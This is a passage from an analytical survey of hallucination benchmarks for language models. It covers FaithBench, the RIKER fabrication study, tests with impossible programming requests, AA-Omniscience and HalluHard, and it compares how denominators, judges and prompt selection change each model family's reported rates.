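| Command-R | 68.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count, but drops to seventh if all three labels count. It often added correct information that the article did not contain. Whether that is a fault depends on the user, so the definition affects the ranking even when people judge the output.

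Many of the gaps are small. For example, GPT-4o had 30 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 33. In a smaller 2024 version of the dataset, Bao and colleagues found the highest unwanted rate for Command-R, not Qwen2.5. The difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B is more convincing, with 40 such summaries against 55. The two models are about the same size and summarised the same articles.

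### Why the selection distorts both results

These percentages don't estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. FaithBench could not include an article if every model summarised it cleanly and all five detectors agreed. Some of the leaderboard's passages were also designed to mislead. One placed a sentence about a song called "Hourglass" next to a sentence about a James Taylor album of the same name, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album.

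Results from Tamber and colleagues suggest how large this effect is. They used one automatic judge to assess new summaries of FaithBench articles and of news articles from RAGTruth. For GPT-4o, the judge flagged 29 of 72 summaries (40%) on FaithBench and 15 of 150 (10%) on RAGTruth. For Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged 44% on FaithBench and 13% on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth articles were also a selected sample, because Tamber and colleagues had dropped those with no hallucinated response in the original data.

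The selection also makes detectors look worse. Bao and colleagues tested them, counting both unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. RAGAS, a method that uses GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim, had the highest balanced accuracy, at 62.3%. HHEM-2.1 reached 55.3% and HHEM-2.1-Open 52.0%, while guessing would give 50%. Most detectors erred mainly by passing unwanted hallucinations as clean.

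When five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one must be wrong, so their average accuracy on disputed summaries cannot exceed 80%. Suppose the detectors disagree on one summary in five, and one detector is right on 95% of undisputed summaries and 55% of disputed ones. Its accuracy would be 87% on a random sample but 55% on a benchmark of disputed summaries.

Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with its best prompt, had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 85% on three other datasets but only 62.5% on FaithBench. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7B detector that was not used to choose FaithBench's articles, fell from about 79% to 55.7%, so the drop is not limited to the detectors used in the selection. Some of the drop may come from the summaries rather than the selection, since FaithBench uses summaries from newer models, whose errors may be harder to spot. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

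FaithBench may also overstate detectors' accuracy in one respect. A hallucinated summary that all five detectors passed as clean did not count as disputed, so it did not help its article get selected. Errors that every detector misses are therefore probably under-represented, although they would do the most to lower a model's rate on the leaderboard.

### Correcting the judge with human examples

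Tamber and colleagues used FaithBench to build a better judge, FaithJudge. It gives a general-purpose language model the article, the new summary, and other models' summaries of the same article with their human annotations. If annotators have already marked a mistake that other models are likely to repeat, the judge can check the new summary for it.

With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. The same model's best result without annotated examples was 68.8%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and 27 of the 203 clean ones (13%). These figures exclude benign and questionable cases, and counting those as hallucinations lowers balanced accuracy to 77.6%.

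FaithJudge also ranked the ten models more like the human annotators did. It reversed the annotators' order for six of the 45 pairs of models, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the leaderboard ranks printed in *FaithBench* reverse only five pairs when all three labels count. The comparison apparently depends on the version of the leaderboard and on how researchers combine the annotators' labels.

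Changing the judge still changes the rate. Tamber and colleagues had three models use FaithJudge's method to judge their own and one another's responses. The table shows the share of each model's 511 responses that each judge flagged.

| Responses written by | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
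| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The same o3-mini responses have a hallucination rate of 5.7% or 18.4%, depending on the judge. The ranking is more stable, with Llama 4 Maverick last under all three judges and only the top two models changing places. A large gap between models can therefore remain when the judge changes, even though the rates and the order of closely ranked models may shift.

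### What a leaderboard needs to know about each family

Tamber and colleagues come closest to publishing a check by model, with a chart that compares FaithJudge's flags with the human labels for each of the ten FaithBench models. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than annotators had labelled unwanted. All three models are open-weight, and a leaderboard using this judge would make them look better than they should. The same happens to Model B in the example above, although the chart doesn't give each model's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

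With those two figures, anyone could rearrange the formula to correct a model's rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For Model B, this gives (10.4 − 5) / (50 − 5), or 12%. The figures must come from the same model and the same kind of article, because a detector's error rates do not reliably carry over to others. FaithJudge's false-positive rate of 13% on FaithBench does not apply to RAGTruth's questions, where it flagged only 1 of 139 answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so subtracting 13 points would give a negative hallucination rate.

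A leaderboard could get the necessary data by having people check random samples of each model's flagged and unflagged summaries. In the example, about 2.3% of Model A's unflagged summaries are hallucinated, compared with 6.7% of Model B's. Checking 400 unflagged summaries from each model would usually be enough to detect that difference. Checking one model per family would be a start, but DeepSeek's two very different rates are a reason to check more than one.

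## The RIKER study: fabrication rates of 35 open-weight models

A leaderboard's rates are only as accurate as its judge. Researchers can avoid using a judge by writing the documents themselves, because they then know the right answer to every question. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) took this approach with 35 open-weight models. Its main result is each model's fabrication rate, the share of unanswerable questions to which the model gives a specific answer. The rates ranged from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 78.27% for IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny.

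Roig also concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does, which would be another reason to add new families to a benchmark before adding more sizes of Llama.

### Documents written from a database

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes the benchmark, RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating). A program first fills a database with invented facts, such as who leases which property, at what rent and from what date. It then inserts these facts into templates, without using a language model, to produce leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The templates vary in wording, section order and optional clauses. Names stay consistent across documents, so the agent who closed a lease can also appear in a field report and an evaluation.

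The program also uses the database to write questions and an answer key. Some questions ask for a fact from one document, such as a monthly rent. Others require several documents, such as how many leases a landlord has. The fabrication rate comes only from questions that have no answer, which are of two types:

- *Non-existent entities*: for example, the question asks for the monthly rent on a lease between two parties who appear nowhere in the documents. The program takes their names from the unused part of the list that supplied the other names, so they look just as plausible. The correct answer is "Unknown".
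- *Absent information*: for example, the question asks for the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The correct answer is "N/A".

The model receives all the documents in its prompt, with a question and instructions for formatting the answer. A program then compares the model's answer with the answer key, so identical answers always get the same score. If the documents leak into training data, anyone can generate new ones.

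The fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the program marks wrong, so a garbled or cut-off answer could also count as a fabrication. This is probably rare, since most models in the first RIKER study reached the length limit in fewer than 0.5% of their responses to unanswerable questions.

The artificial documents are a bigger limitation. They are all in English, and Roig notes that they lack the scanning errors, inconsistent formatting and contradictions of real business records. Models might fabricate more or less often on messier documents.

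Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which develops AI software for businesses. Signal65, an analyst firm that advises technology companies, supplied much of the computing hardware. Kamiwaza has an interest in other companies adopting the benchmark, but no obvious stake in which model does best.

### What 172 billion tokens measure

Roig tested all 35 models with 32,000 tokens of documents (32K), 26 of them with 128K and 11 with 200K. Models that did not support the longer inputs were left out of those tests. Roig ran each model at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Roig ran each combination eight times, on up to three kinds of hardware, for a total of 4,264 runs and about 172 billion tokens.

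The token count is a better measure of how much compute the study used than of how precise its results are. More than 99% of the tokens are input, mostly the same documents sent again with each new question. The published rates imply about 126 unanswerable questions at 32K. Asking each one eight times shows how consistently a model answers it, but doesn't make the set of questions more varied. For a model with a fabrication rate of 20%, the choice of questions alone could leave a margin of error of up to ±7 percentage points.

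In the first RIKER study, which had only about 11 unanswerable questions at 32K, Qwen3 Next 80B had a fabrication rate of 40.9%. In the 2026 study, its rate was 7.0%. Roig had already suspected that the first figure was due to the small number of questions.

Rates also changed when the question sets were larger. In an additional test at 128K, Roig used four sets of 150 unanswerable questions. DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 17.3%, compared with a best rate of 7.4% at the same length in the 2026 study. Llama 3.1 70B had 38.8%, compared with 56.7%. GLM 4.5 was low both times, at 2.1% and 3.2%. The large gap between GLM 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B therefore seems reliable, but the exact rates depend on the questions.

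### Fabrication rates by model

Roig reports each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature and on any hardware. This makes every model look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use, especially if Roig tested it on several kinds of hardware. DeepSeek V3.1's rate at 32K was 6.35% on NVIDIA processors but 14.38% on AMD ones. Roig suspects that an older version of the software that ran the model caused the difference.

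The table shows best-case fabrication rates for 15 of the models. Sizes are total parameter counts, and a dash means Roig did not test the model at that length.

| Model | Size | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 355B | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| GLM 4.6 | 355B | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 355B | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 230B | 6.6% | 7.2% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671B | 6.4% | 7.4% | – |
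| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 26.5% | 30.5% | – |
| Qwen3 Next | 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 4B (July 2025) | 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3 4B (original) | 4B | 57.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 32B | 43.1% | 34.4% | – |
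| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 7B | 78.3% | 85.8% | – |

At 32K, seven of the 35 models had rates below 10%, and the median was about 26%. Ten of the 16 Qwen models fell between 20% and 27%.

A model could get a fabrication rate of 0% by answering "Unknown" to everything, so the rate only makes sense alongside the model's accuracy on answerable questions. GLM 4.5 passes this check, answering 97.7% of single-document questions correctly. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had similar accuracy on these questions (91.5% and 90.2%), but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. A benchmark with only answerable questions would not show this difference.

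### Longer inputs and higher temperatures

Between context lengths of 32K and 128K tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. A lower rate is not always an improvement. Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell from 47% to 28%, but at 128K the model got only 29% of all questions right.

Models with the same fabrication rate on short inputs can differ greatly on longer ones. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next both had a rate of 7.0% at 32K, but at 200K the rate was 69.5% for GLM 4.6 and 10.3% for Qwen3 Next. The longer inputs also contain more documents (637 at 200K against 110 at 32K in the first study), so the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having a larger number of similar documents that a model could confuse.

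No model had a fabrication rate below 10% at 200K, but only 11 models were tested at that length, and they did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32K. Newer models did better in a later test by Signal65 and Kamiwaza. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) reports that nine models in that test had rates below 10% at 200K in at least one configuration. The largest Qwen3.5 model had a rate of 0.3%.

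Temperature matters less. Roig compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 combinations, and one of the three higher temperatures did in the other 48. If temperature made no difference, 0 would have come out best in only 22 or 23 combinations, about half as many as it did. Roig nevertheless concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

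A better argument against temperature 0 is that models get stuck repeating themselves more often. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at temperature 0, compared with 2% at temperature 1.

### Family against size

Roig bases the claim about families on the table of fabrication rates, not a statistical test. The GLM and MiniMax models have low rates at every size tested, while the Llama 3 models have high rates from 1B to 405B. Roig describes the 405B model's rate as comparable to the 8B model's.

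The next table groups all 35 models by family, with their best-case rates at 32K.

| Family | Models | Sizes | Release dates | Fabrication rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 16 | 4B–480B | Sept 2024–Sept 2025 | 7.0%–57.4% |
| Llama | 8 | 1B–405B | July 2024–April 2025 | 26.5%–49.5% |
| GLM | 4 | 106B–355B | July–Dec 2025 | 1.2%–16.3% |
| Granite | 3 | 3B–32B | Oct 2025 | 43.1%–78.3% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 671B | Dec 2024–Aug 2025 | 6.4%–26.5% |
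| MiniMax | 2 | 230B | Oct–Dec 2025 | 5.1%–6.6% |

The three families with the lowest average rates have no model below 100B. MiniMax's low rates "across all sizes" come from two model versions of the same size. These data don't show whether an 8B GLM model would fabricate less than an 8B Llama.

Larger models seem to fabricate less often in the three families that cover a wide range of sizes. The largest Llama and the largest Granite have the lowest rates in their families, and the three Qwen models with the lowest rates all have at least 80B parameters. Llama 3.1 405B fabricates about a third less often than Llama 3.1 8B (26.5% against 40.0%).

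However, fabrication rates differed between model families even at similar sizes. Qwen2.5 72B had a rate of 21.4%, compared with 41.7% and 49.5% for the two 70B Llama models. Among models above 100B, Qwen's rates ranged from 12% to 23% and Llama's from 27% to 44%.

The published rates and parameter counts allow a rough test of Roig's claim. Family alone accounts for about 64% of the variance in the models' fabrication rates at 32K, and size alone (on a logarithmic scale) for about 41%. Family has an advantage in this comparison because six family averages can fit 35 rates more closely than one straight line can. Adjusting for that leaves family at 58% and size at about 40%. Within a family, a model ten times as large has a rate about 9 percentage points lower on average. The claim therefore holds for these 35 models, although size matters more than Roig suggests.

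### What else differs between families

Family may predict fabrication mainly because it is related to other factors, such as release date. All seven models with rates below 10% came out in the second half of 2025, while every Llama model in the study came out by April 2025. But newer models don't always fabricate less. GLM's rate rose with each version, from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 7.0% for 4.6 and 16.3% for 4.7.

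Another is post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and, in some cases, to abstain. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 are the same size, but their fabrication rates are 26.5% and 6.4%. The original Qwen3 4B had a rate of 57.4%, compared with 25.3% for the July 2025 version. These gaps within a family are as large as many gaps between families. They fit Roig's suggestion that fabrication depends mostly on training. But Roig did not compare training methods, so the study can't show which part of training matters.

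Settings also make a difference. Many newer models have an optional thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. At 32K, Lewis found that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had a fabrication rate of 69.9% without thinking and 2.0% with it. The Qwen3.5 models show the effects of both thinking and size:

| Qwen3.5 model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 75.1% | – |
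| 2B | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| 4B | 18.7% | 5.1% |
| 9B | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| 27B | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| 35B | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| 122B | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| 397B | 3.7% | 0.3% |

With thinking turned off, a single generation of one family covers almost the whole range of fabrication rates that Roig found across six families. Rates generally fall with size, but the 27B and 35B models do slightly worse than the 9B. Turning thinking on doesn't always help, and it raised the rate for Qwen3.6 27B, a later model, from 14.4% to 28.4%. A statement such as "Qwen fabricates on about a quarter of unanswerable questions" is therefore only meaningful for particular versions, sizes and settings.

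The choice of models also limits what the study can show about model families. Qwen and Llama supply 24 of the 35 models, and one of the Qwen models is a compressed copy of another. Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Falcon are missing. The first RIKER study included Mistral Large 3, which had a rate of 28.4% at 32K, but on only about 11 questions. Lewis added Gemma 4, Kimi K2.5 and Nemotron 3, but more than half of the 91 entries are Qwen models in various configurations. Gemma 4 31B had a rate of 7.5% without thinking, lower than any Llama model's, which nobody could have predicted from the families in Roig's study.

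### Impossible programming requests

The results for model size were different in *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), which tested 17 open-weight models on 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil or that contained a trap, such as a misspelled package name. Some requests were impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named software that does not exist, such as the JavaScript package dotenv-vault-lite. Sixteen of the 17 models wrote code or instructions for using this package. An attacker could register such a name and publish malicious code under it.

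Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and gave it a note explaining what was wrong with each request. The judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses. Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the requests. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 similar requests that had a solution, so they were not overcautious.

The table shows the share of responses that the judge labelled as hallucinations, by model size.

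| Type of request | Up to 7B | 14B–32B | 80B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Invented packages and features | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognising invented names. One likely reason is that well-known impossibility results appear in textbooks and papers, whereas the training data contains no statement that a particular package does not exist.

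The size groups also differ in numerical precision and release date. All the models up to 32B ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, and the larger ones ran at full precision. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026.

Comparisons within a family avoid some of these problems, but the effect of size differs between families. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and 120B both hallucinated on 46% of requests. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the rate fell from 69% at 7B to 37% at 32B, with both models compressed.

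Hallucination rates also differ among models of similar size. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated on 29% of requests, Granite 4.1 30B on 40%, Qwen3-Coder 30B on 56% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B on 68%. The last model could be counted in either the DeepSeek or the Qwen family, because DeepSeek made it by giving a Qwen2.5 model further training. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which also derives from Qwen2.5, hallucinated on only 37% of requests.

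A low rate on one task doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. With thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated answers to 9.5% of RIKER's unanswerable questions at a 32K context length, but it hallucinated on 53% of the programming requests, including every one that named an invented JavaScript or Rust package. In RIKER, a model can check whether a name appears in the documents, but without documents it has to rely on what it learned in training.

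## AA-Omniscience and HalluHard: why one model gets very different rates

Two benchmarks can differ on which of two models hallucinates more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) reports hallucination rates of 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) reports 79.5% for Haiku and 64.8% for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran at a higher reasoning setting in *AA-Omniscience*, but that is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. The benchmarks use different tasks and, just as importantly, different denominators for the hallucination rate.

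### AA-Omniscience: short questions and permission to abstain

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

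Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, puts each response in one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. The hallucination rate is then

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + abstained)

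The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Jackson and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and an index that subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. A model that abstained from every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

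Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are all in English, that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, and that GPT-5's wording could favor OpenAI's models. The first two limits could matter for model families whose developers train on a different mix of languages.

### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. One is cautious and the other knows more but rarely abstains:

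| | Cautious model | Knowledgeable model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong | 20 | 18 |
| Abstained | 60 | 2 |
| **Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly** | 20/80 = 25% | 18/20 = 90% |
| **Wrong, out of all questions** | 20/100 = 20% | 18/100 = 18% |
| **Wrong, out of answers given** | 20/40 = 50% | 18/98 = 18% |

AA-Omniscience uses the first of these denominators, so the cautious model looks far better, although it gives more wrong answers. This is a reasonable measure of whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge, for example when a developer wants it to pass hard questions to a search engine. But a reader would find errors in half of the cautious model's answers and fewer than a fifth of the other model's.

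If a benchmark publishes both accuracy and the hallucination rate, readers can recover the number of wrong answers:

wrong answers per 100 questions = hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)

The next table does this for seven models. The last column leaves out partially correct answers because their number cannot be calculated from accuracy and the hallucination rate alone.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong, out of correct and wrong answers |
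|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49%* | 31 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33% | 39% | 26 | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 46% | 51% | 28 | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57%* | 12 | 13% |

(*Calculated from accuracy and the index. Fable 5.2's figures come from a later, harder set of questions.)

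Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, but when they answer, both models are wrong at about the same rate. Haiku gets its low rate by abstaining on roughly six questions in ten.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that the hallucination rate in the open-weight Kimi family had risen from 39% for Kimi K2.6 to 51% for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI planned to release. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, and the share of answers that were wrong fell. The hallucination rate rose because Kimi K3 answered 13 more questions in every 100 correctly, and the rate's denominator excludes correct answers.

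Fable 5.2 is an even clearer case. In December 2026 it had the highest accuracy and the highest index on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, yet its hallucination rate must have been around 57%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 79 correctly and only about 12 incorrectly, but the hallucination rate is calculated from just the 21 it didn't answer correctly.

Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to very small models. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in September, at 1%. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest in December, at 8%, behind two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at 4%. A model with a rate of 1% abstains or gives a partial answer on 99% of the questions it doesn't get right. Since a model as small as MiniCPM5-1B is unlikely to answer many expert questions correctly, it probably abstained on nearly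 all of them.

The December figures are not comparable with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' index. But a model that had answered all the removed questions correctly would keep the same hallucination rate, since the rate's denominator excludes correct answers.

### GLM, DeepSeek and the limits of a published rate

Two leading open-weight families, GLM and DeepSeek, have very different hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) listed rates of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three closed models fell between them: Claude Opus 4.8 at 36%, Claude Fable 5 at 48% and GPT-5.5 at 86%.

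The post does not give accuracy, but the rates are far enough apart to show that GLM-5.2 gave fewer wrong answers than DeepSeek V4 Pro to the same questions. GLM-5.2 could have been wrong on at most about 28 questions in 100, and only if it got none right. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have been wrong on 31 even with an accuracy of 67%, the highest on the board three months later. The rates don't show whether GLM-5.2's answers were more reliable, since it may have answered fewer questions.

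The post attributes the difference to size, arguing that very large models never learned to say that they don't know. The broader data give this little support. Jackson and colleagues found that among open-weight models, accuracy rises with parameter count, but hallucination rates follow no consistent trend. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2 (1.6 trillion against 753 billion), but their developers also use different training methods. The post's experiment was a single programming question, which GLM-5.2 recognized as impossible and DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to solve.

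### HalluHard: conversations with citations

Abstaining is much less natural in HalluHard. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and most call for a long answer. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping a cluster of computers in sync. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so the model being tested answers three times. Outside programming, the instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

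Fan and colleagues check the answers with an automatic judge based on GPT-5-mini. The judge extracts claims that come with a citation, searches the web for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist as cited or does not fully support it. In one example, a model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA benchmark but said that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, while the paper specifies that its answers should not change over time.

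Under HalluHard's judging instructions for legal cases, a citation with a wrong year or page number fails, even if the judge can identify the intended case. A description with several parts also fails if the source doesn't support every part. A true statement with a faulty citation can therefore raise a model's hallucination rate on HalluHard, but not on AA-Omniscience, where models don't cite sources.

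For the three domains with citations, the denominator is the number of claims the judge could check, up to five per response. The extractor skips statements of uncertainty, so abstaining on part of a question usually shrinks the denominator instead of adding a claim that isn't hallucinated. For programming, the denominator is the number of responses, and a response counts as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package, function or argument. The published average weights the four domains equally, so it combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

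The table shows some of the results without web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.7, thinking | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% | 80.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
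| GPT-5, thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |

The three open-weight families are within about four points of one another on average, but DeepSeek does better than GLM in law and worse in programming. Within programming, GLM-4.7's hallucination rate was 42% in Python and 73% in Scala, so the same model would have a lower overall rate on a benchmark with more Python.

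The judge is probably not accurate enough to settle small differences. Two postgraduate students labeled more than 120 claims from ten responses about research papers. The judge agreed with them on 97% of decisions about whether the source existed, but only 87.9% about whether it supported the claim. Fan and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each model that wrote the claims, so the judge, like the Vectara leaderboard's detector, may be better at catching some models' errors than others'.

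### Web search and later turns

Web search changed the rates and the models' ranking. It lowered the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2% and for GPT-5.2 from 53.8% to 38.2%, which put Opus ahead. On research questions, GPT-5.2 cited a missing or misdescribed source in 28.1% of its claims without search and 6.4% with it. With search, the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. Search mostly helped the model find real papers, but the model remained unreliable about their contents.

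Fan and colleagues ran no open-weight model with search, because the developers' APIs did not offer it. Only the results without search therefore allow a fair comparison of open-weight and closed models on HalluHard. Comparing GLM-4.7's 77.1% with Opus's 30.2%, for example, would be misleading because only Opus had search.

In the domains with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Depending on the model, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in its first answer reappeared in later answers. In programming, rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower. The simulated user responds to what the model has just written, so two models get the same opening question but different follow-ups, which may explain part of any difference between their rates.

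### Why abstention depends on the task

A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues helps explain why a model that abstains readily on AA-Omniscience might not do so on HalluHard. They wrote 350 short questions, some about made-up things and others about obscure real ones. Models abstained much more often on these questions than in the long conversations.

The models were also more likely to abstain when the subject was invented. For art and research, the questions about real and invented items used the same templates, such as who wrote a given paper, so the wording cannot explain the difference. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure painting or paper, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to answer correctly. If so, a benchmark of invented subjects will tend to give lower hallucination rates than one of obscure facts.

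Turning on thinking made GPT-5.2 abstain more often and the DeepSeek models abstain less often. A ranking of the two families can therefore depend on whether thinking was on.

### Prompts that drop out model by model

Every model gets the same questions in AA-Omniscience, but the hallucination rate is calculated on a different subset for each. The subset is 84% of the questions for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 21% for Fable 5.2, whose subset presumably contains some of the hardest questions. The same problem arises when researchers filter prompts separately for each model.

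*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including models from Yi and Solar, two families that seldom appear in hallucination research. The 200 prompts asked about recurring events in 2020 and 2022, for example who won the Boston Marathon men's race. Each model answered each prompt 150 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the responses. Its labels matched human labels on 87.9% of a sample of 1,000 responses.

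The researchers wanted to know whether a model's correct answers to a prompt resemble one another more than its wrong answers do. This requires several answers of each kind, so they dropped a prompt for any model that gave fewer than five correct or fewer than five hallucinated responses to it. The filter removed 12% of the prompts for Solar and 41.5% for Yi, and the hallucination rates, which run from 66.4% to 87.6%, cover only the prompts that remained.

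The last column below shows how much the dropped prompts could change each model's rate. The lower figure assumes the model was always right on them, and the higher figure assumes it was always wrong. For Yi, 86.9% of the remaining 58.5% gives 51%, and adding the 41.5% that were dropped gives 92%.

| Model | Prompts dropped | Rate on remaining prompts | Possible rate on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
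| Phi-4 14B | 20.5% | 66.4% | 53%–73% |
| Solar 10.7B | 12.0% | 73.4% | 65%–77% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.0% | 78.0% | 62%–82% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.0% | 78.5% | 61%–83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5% | 81.4% | 66%–85% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 32.0% | 84.8% | 58%–90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5% | 85.9% | 73%–88% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15.0% | 86.3% | 73%–88% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 41.5% | 86.9% | 51%–92% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0% | 87.6% | 64%–91% |

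The ranges overlap for all but two of the 45 pairs of models. Only Phi-4 and each of the two Gemma models keep the same order whatever happened on the dropped prompts, and their ranges barely separate. The extremes are unlikely, since these models were wrong most of the time and probably got most of their dropped prompts wrong as well. But even if every model got all its dropped prompts wrong, Yi would overtake Mistral as the model with the highest rate.

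The rates are also weak evidence about the chat versions of these models, because all ten were base models, which have had no post-training. Ricco and colleagues excluded responses that admitted ignorance, but these made up less than 1% of the total. Their prompt asked for extensive answers with added details, which gave the models more chances to include something false.

### Which comparisons between families hold up

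Few of the published orderings survive a change of benchmark:

| Comparison | AA-Omniscience | HalluHard, no search |
|---|---|---|
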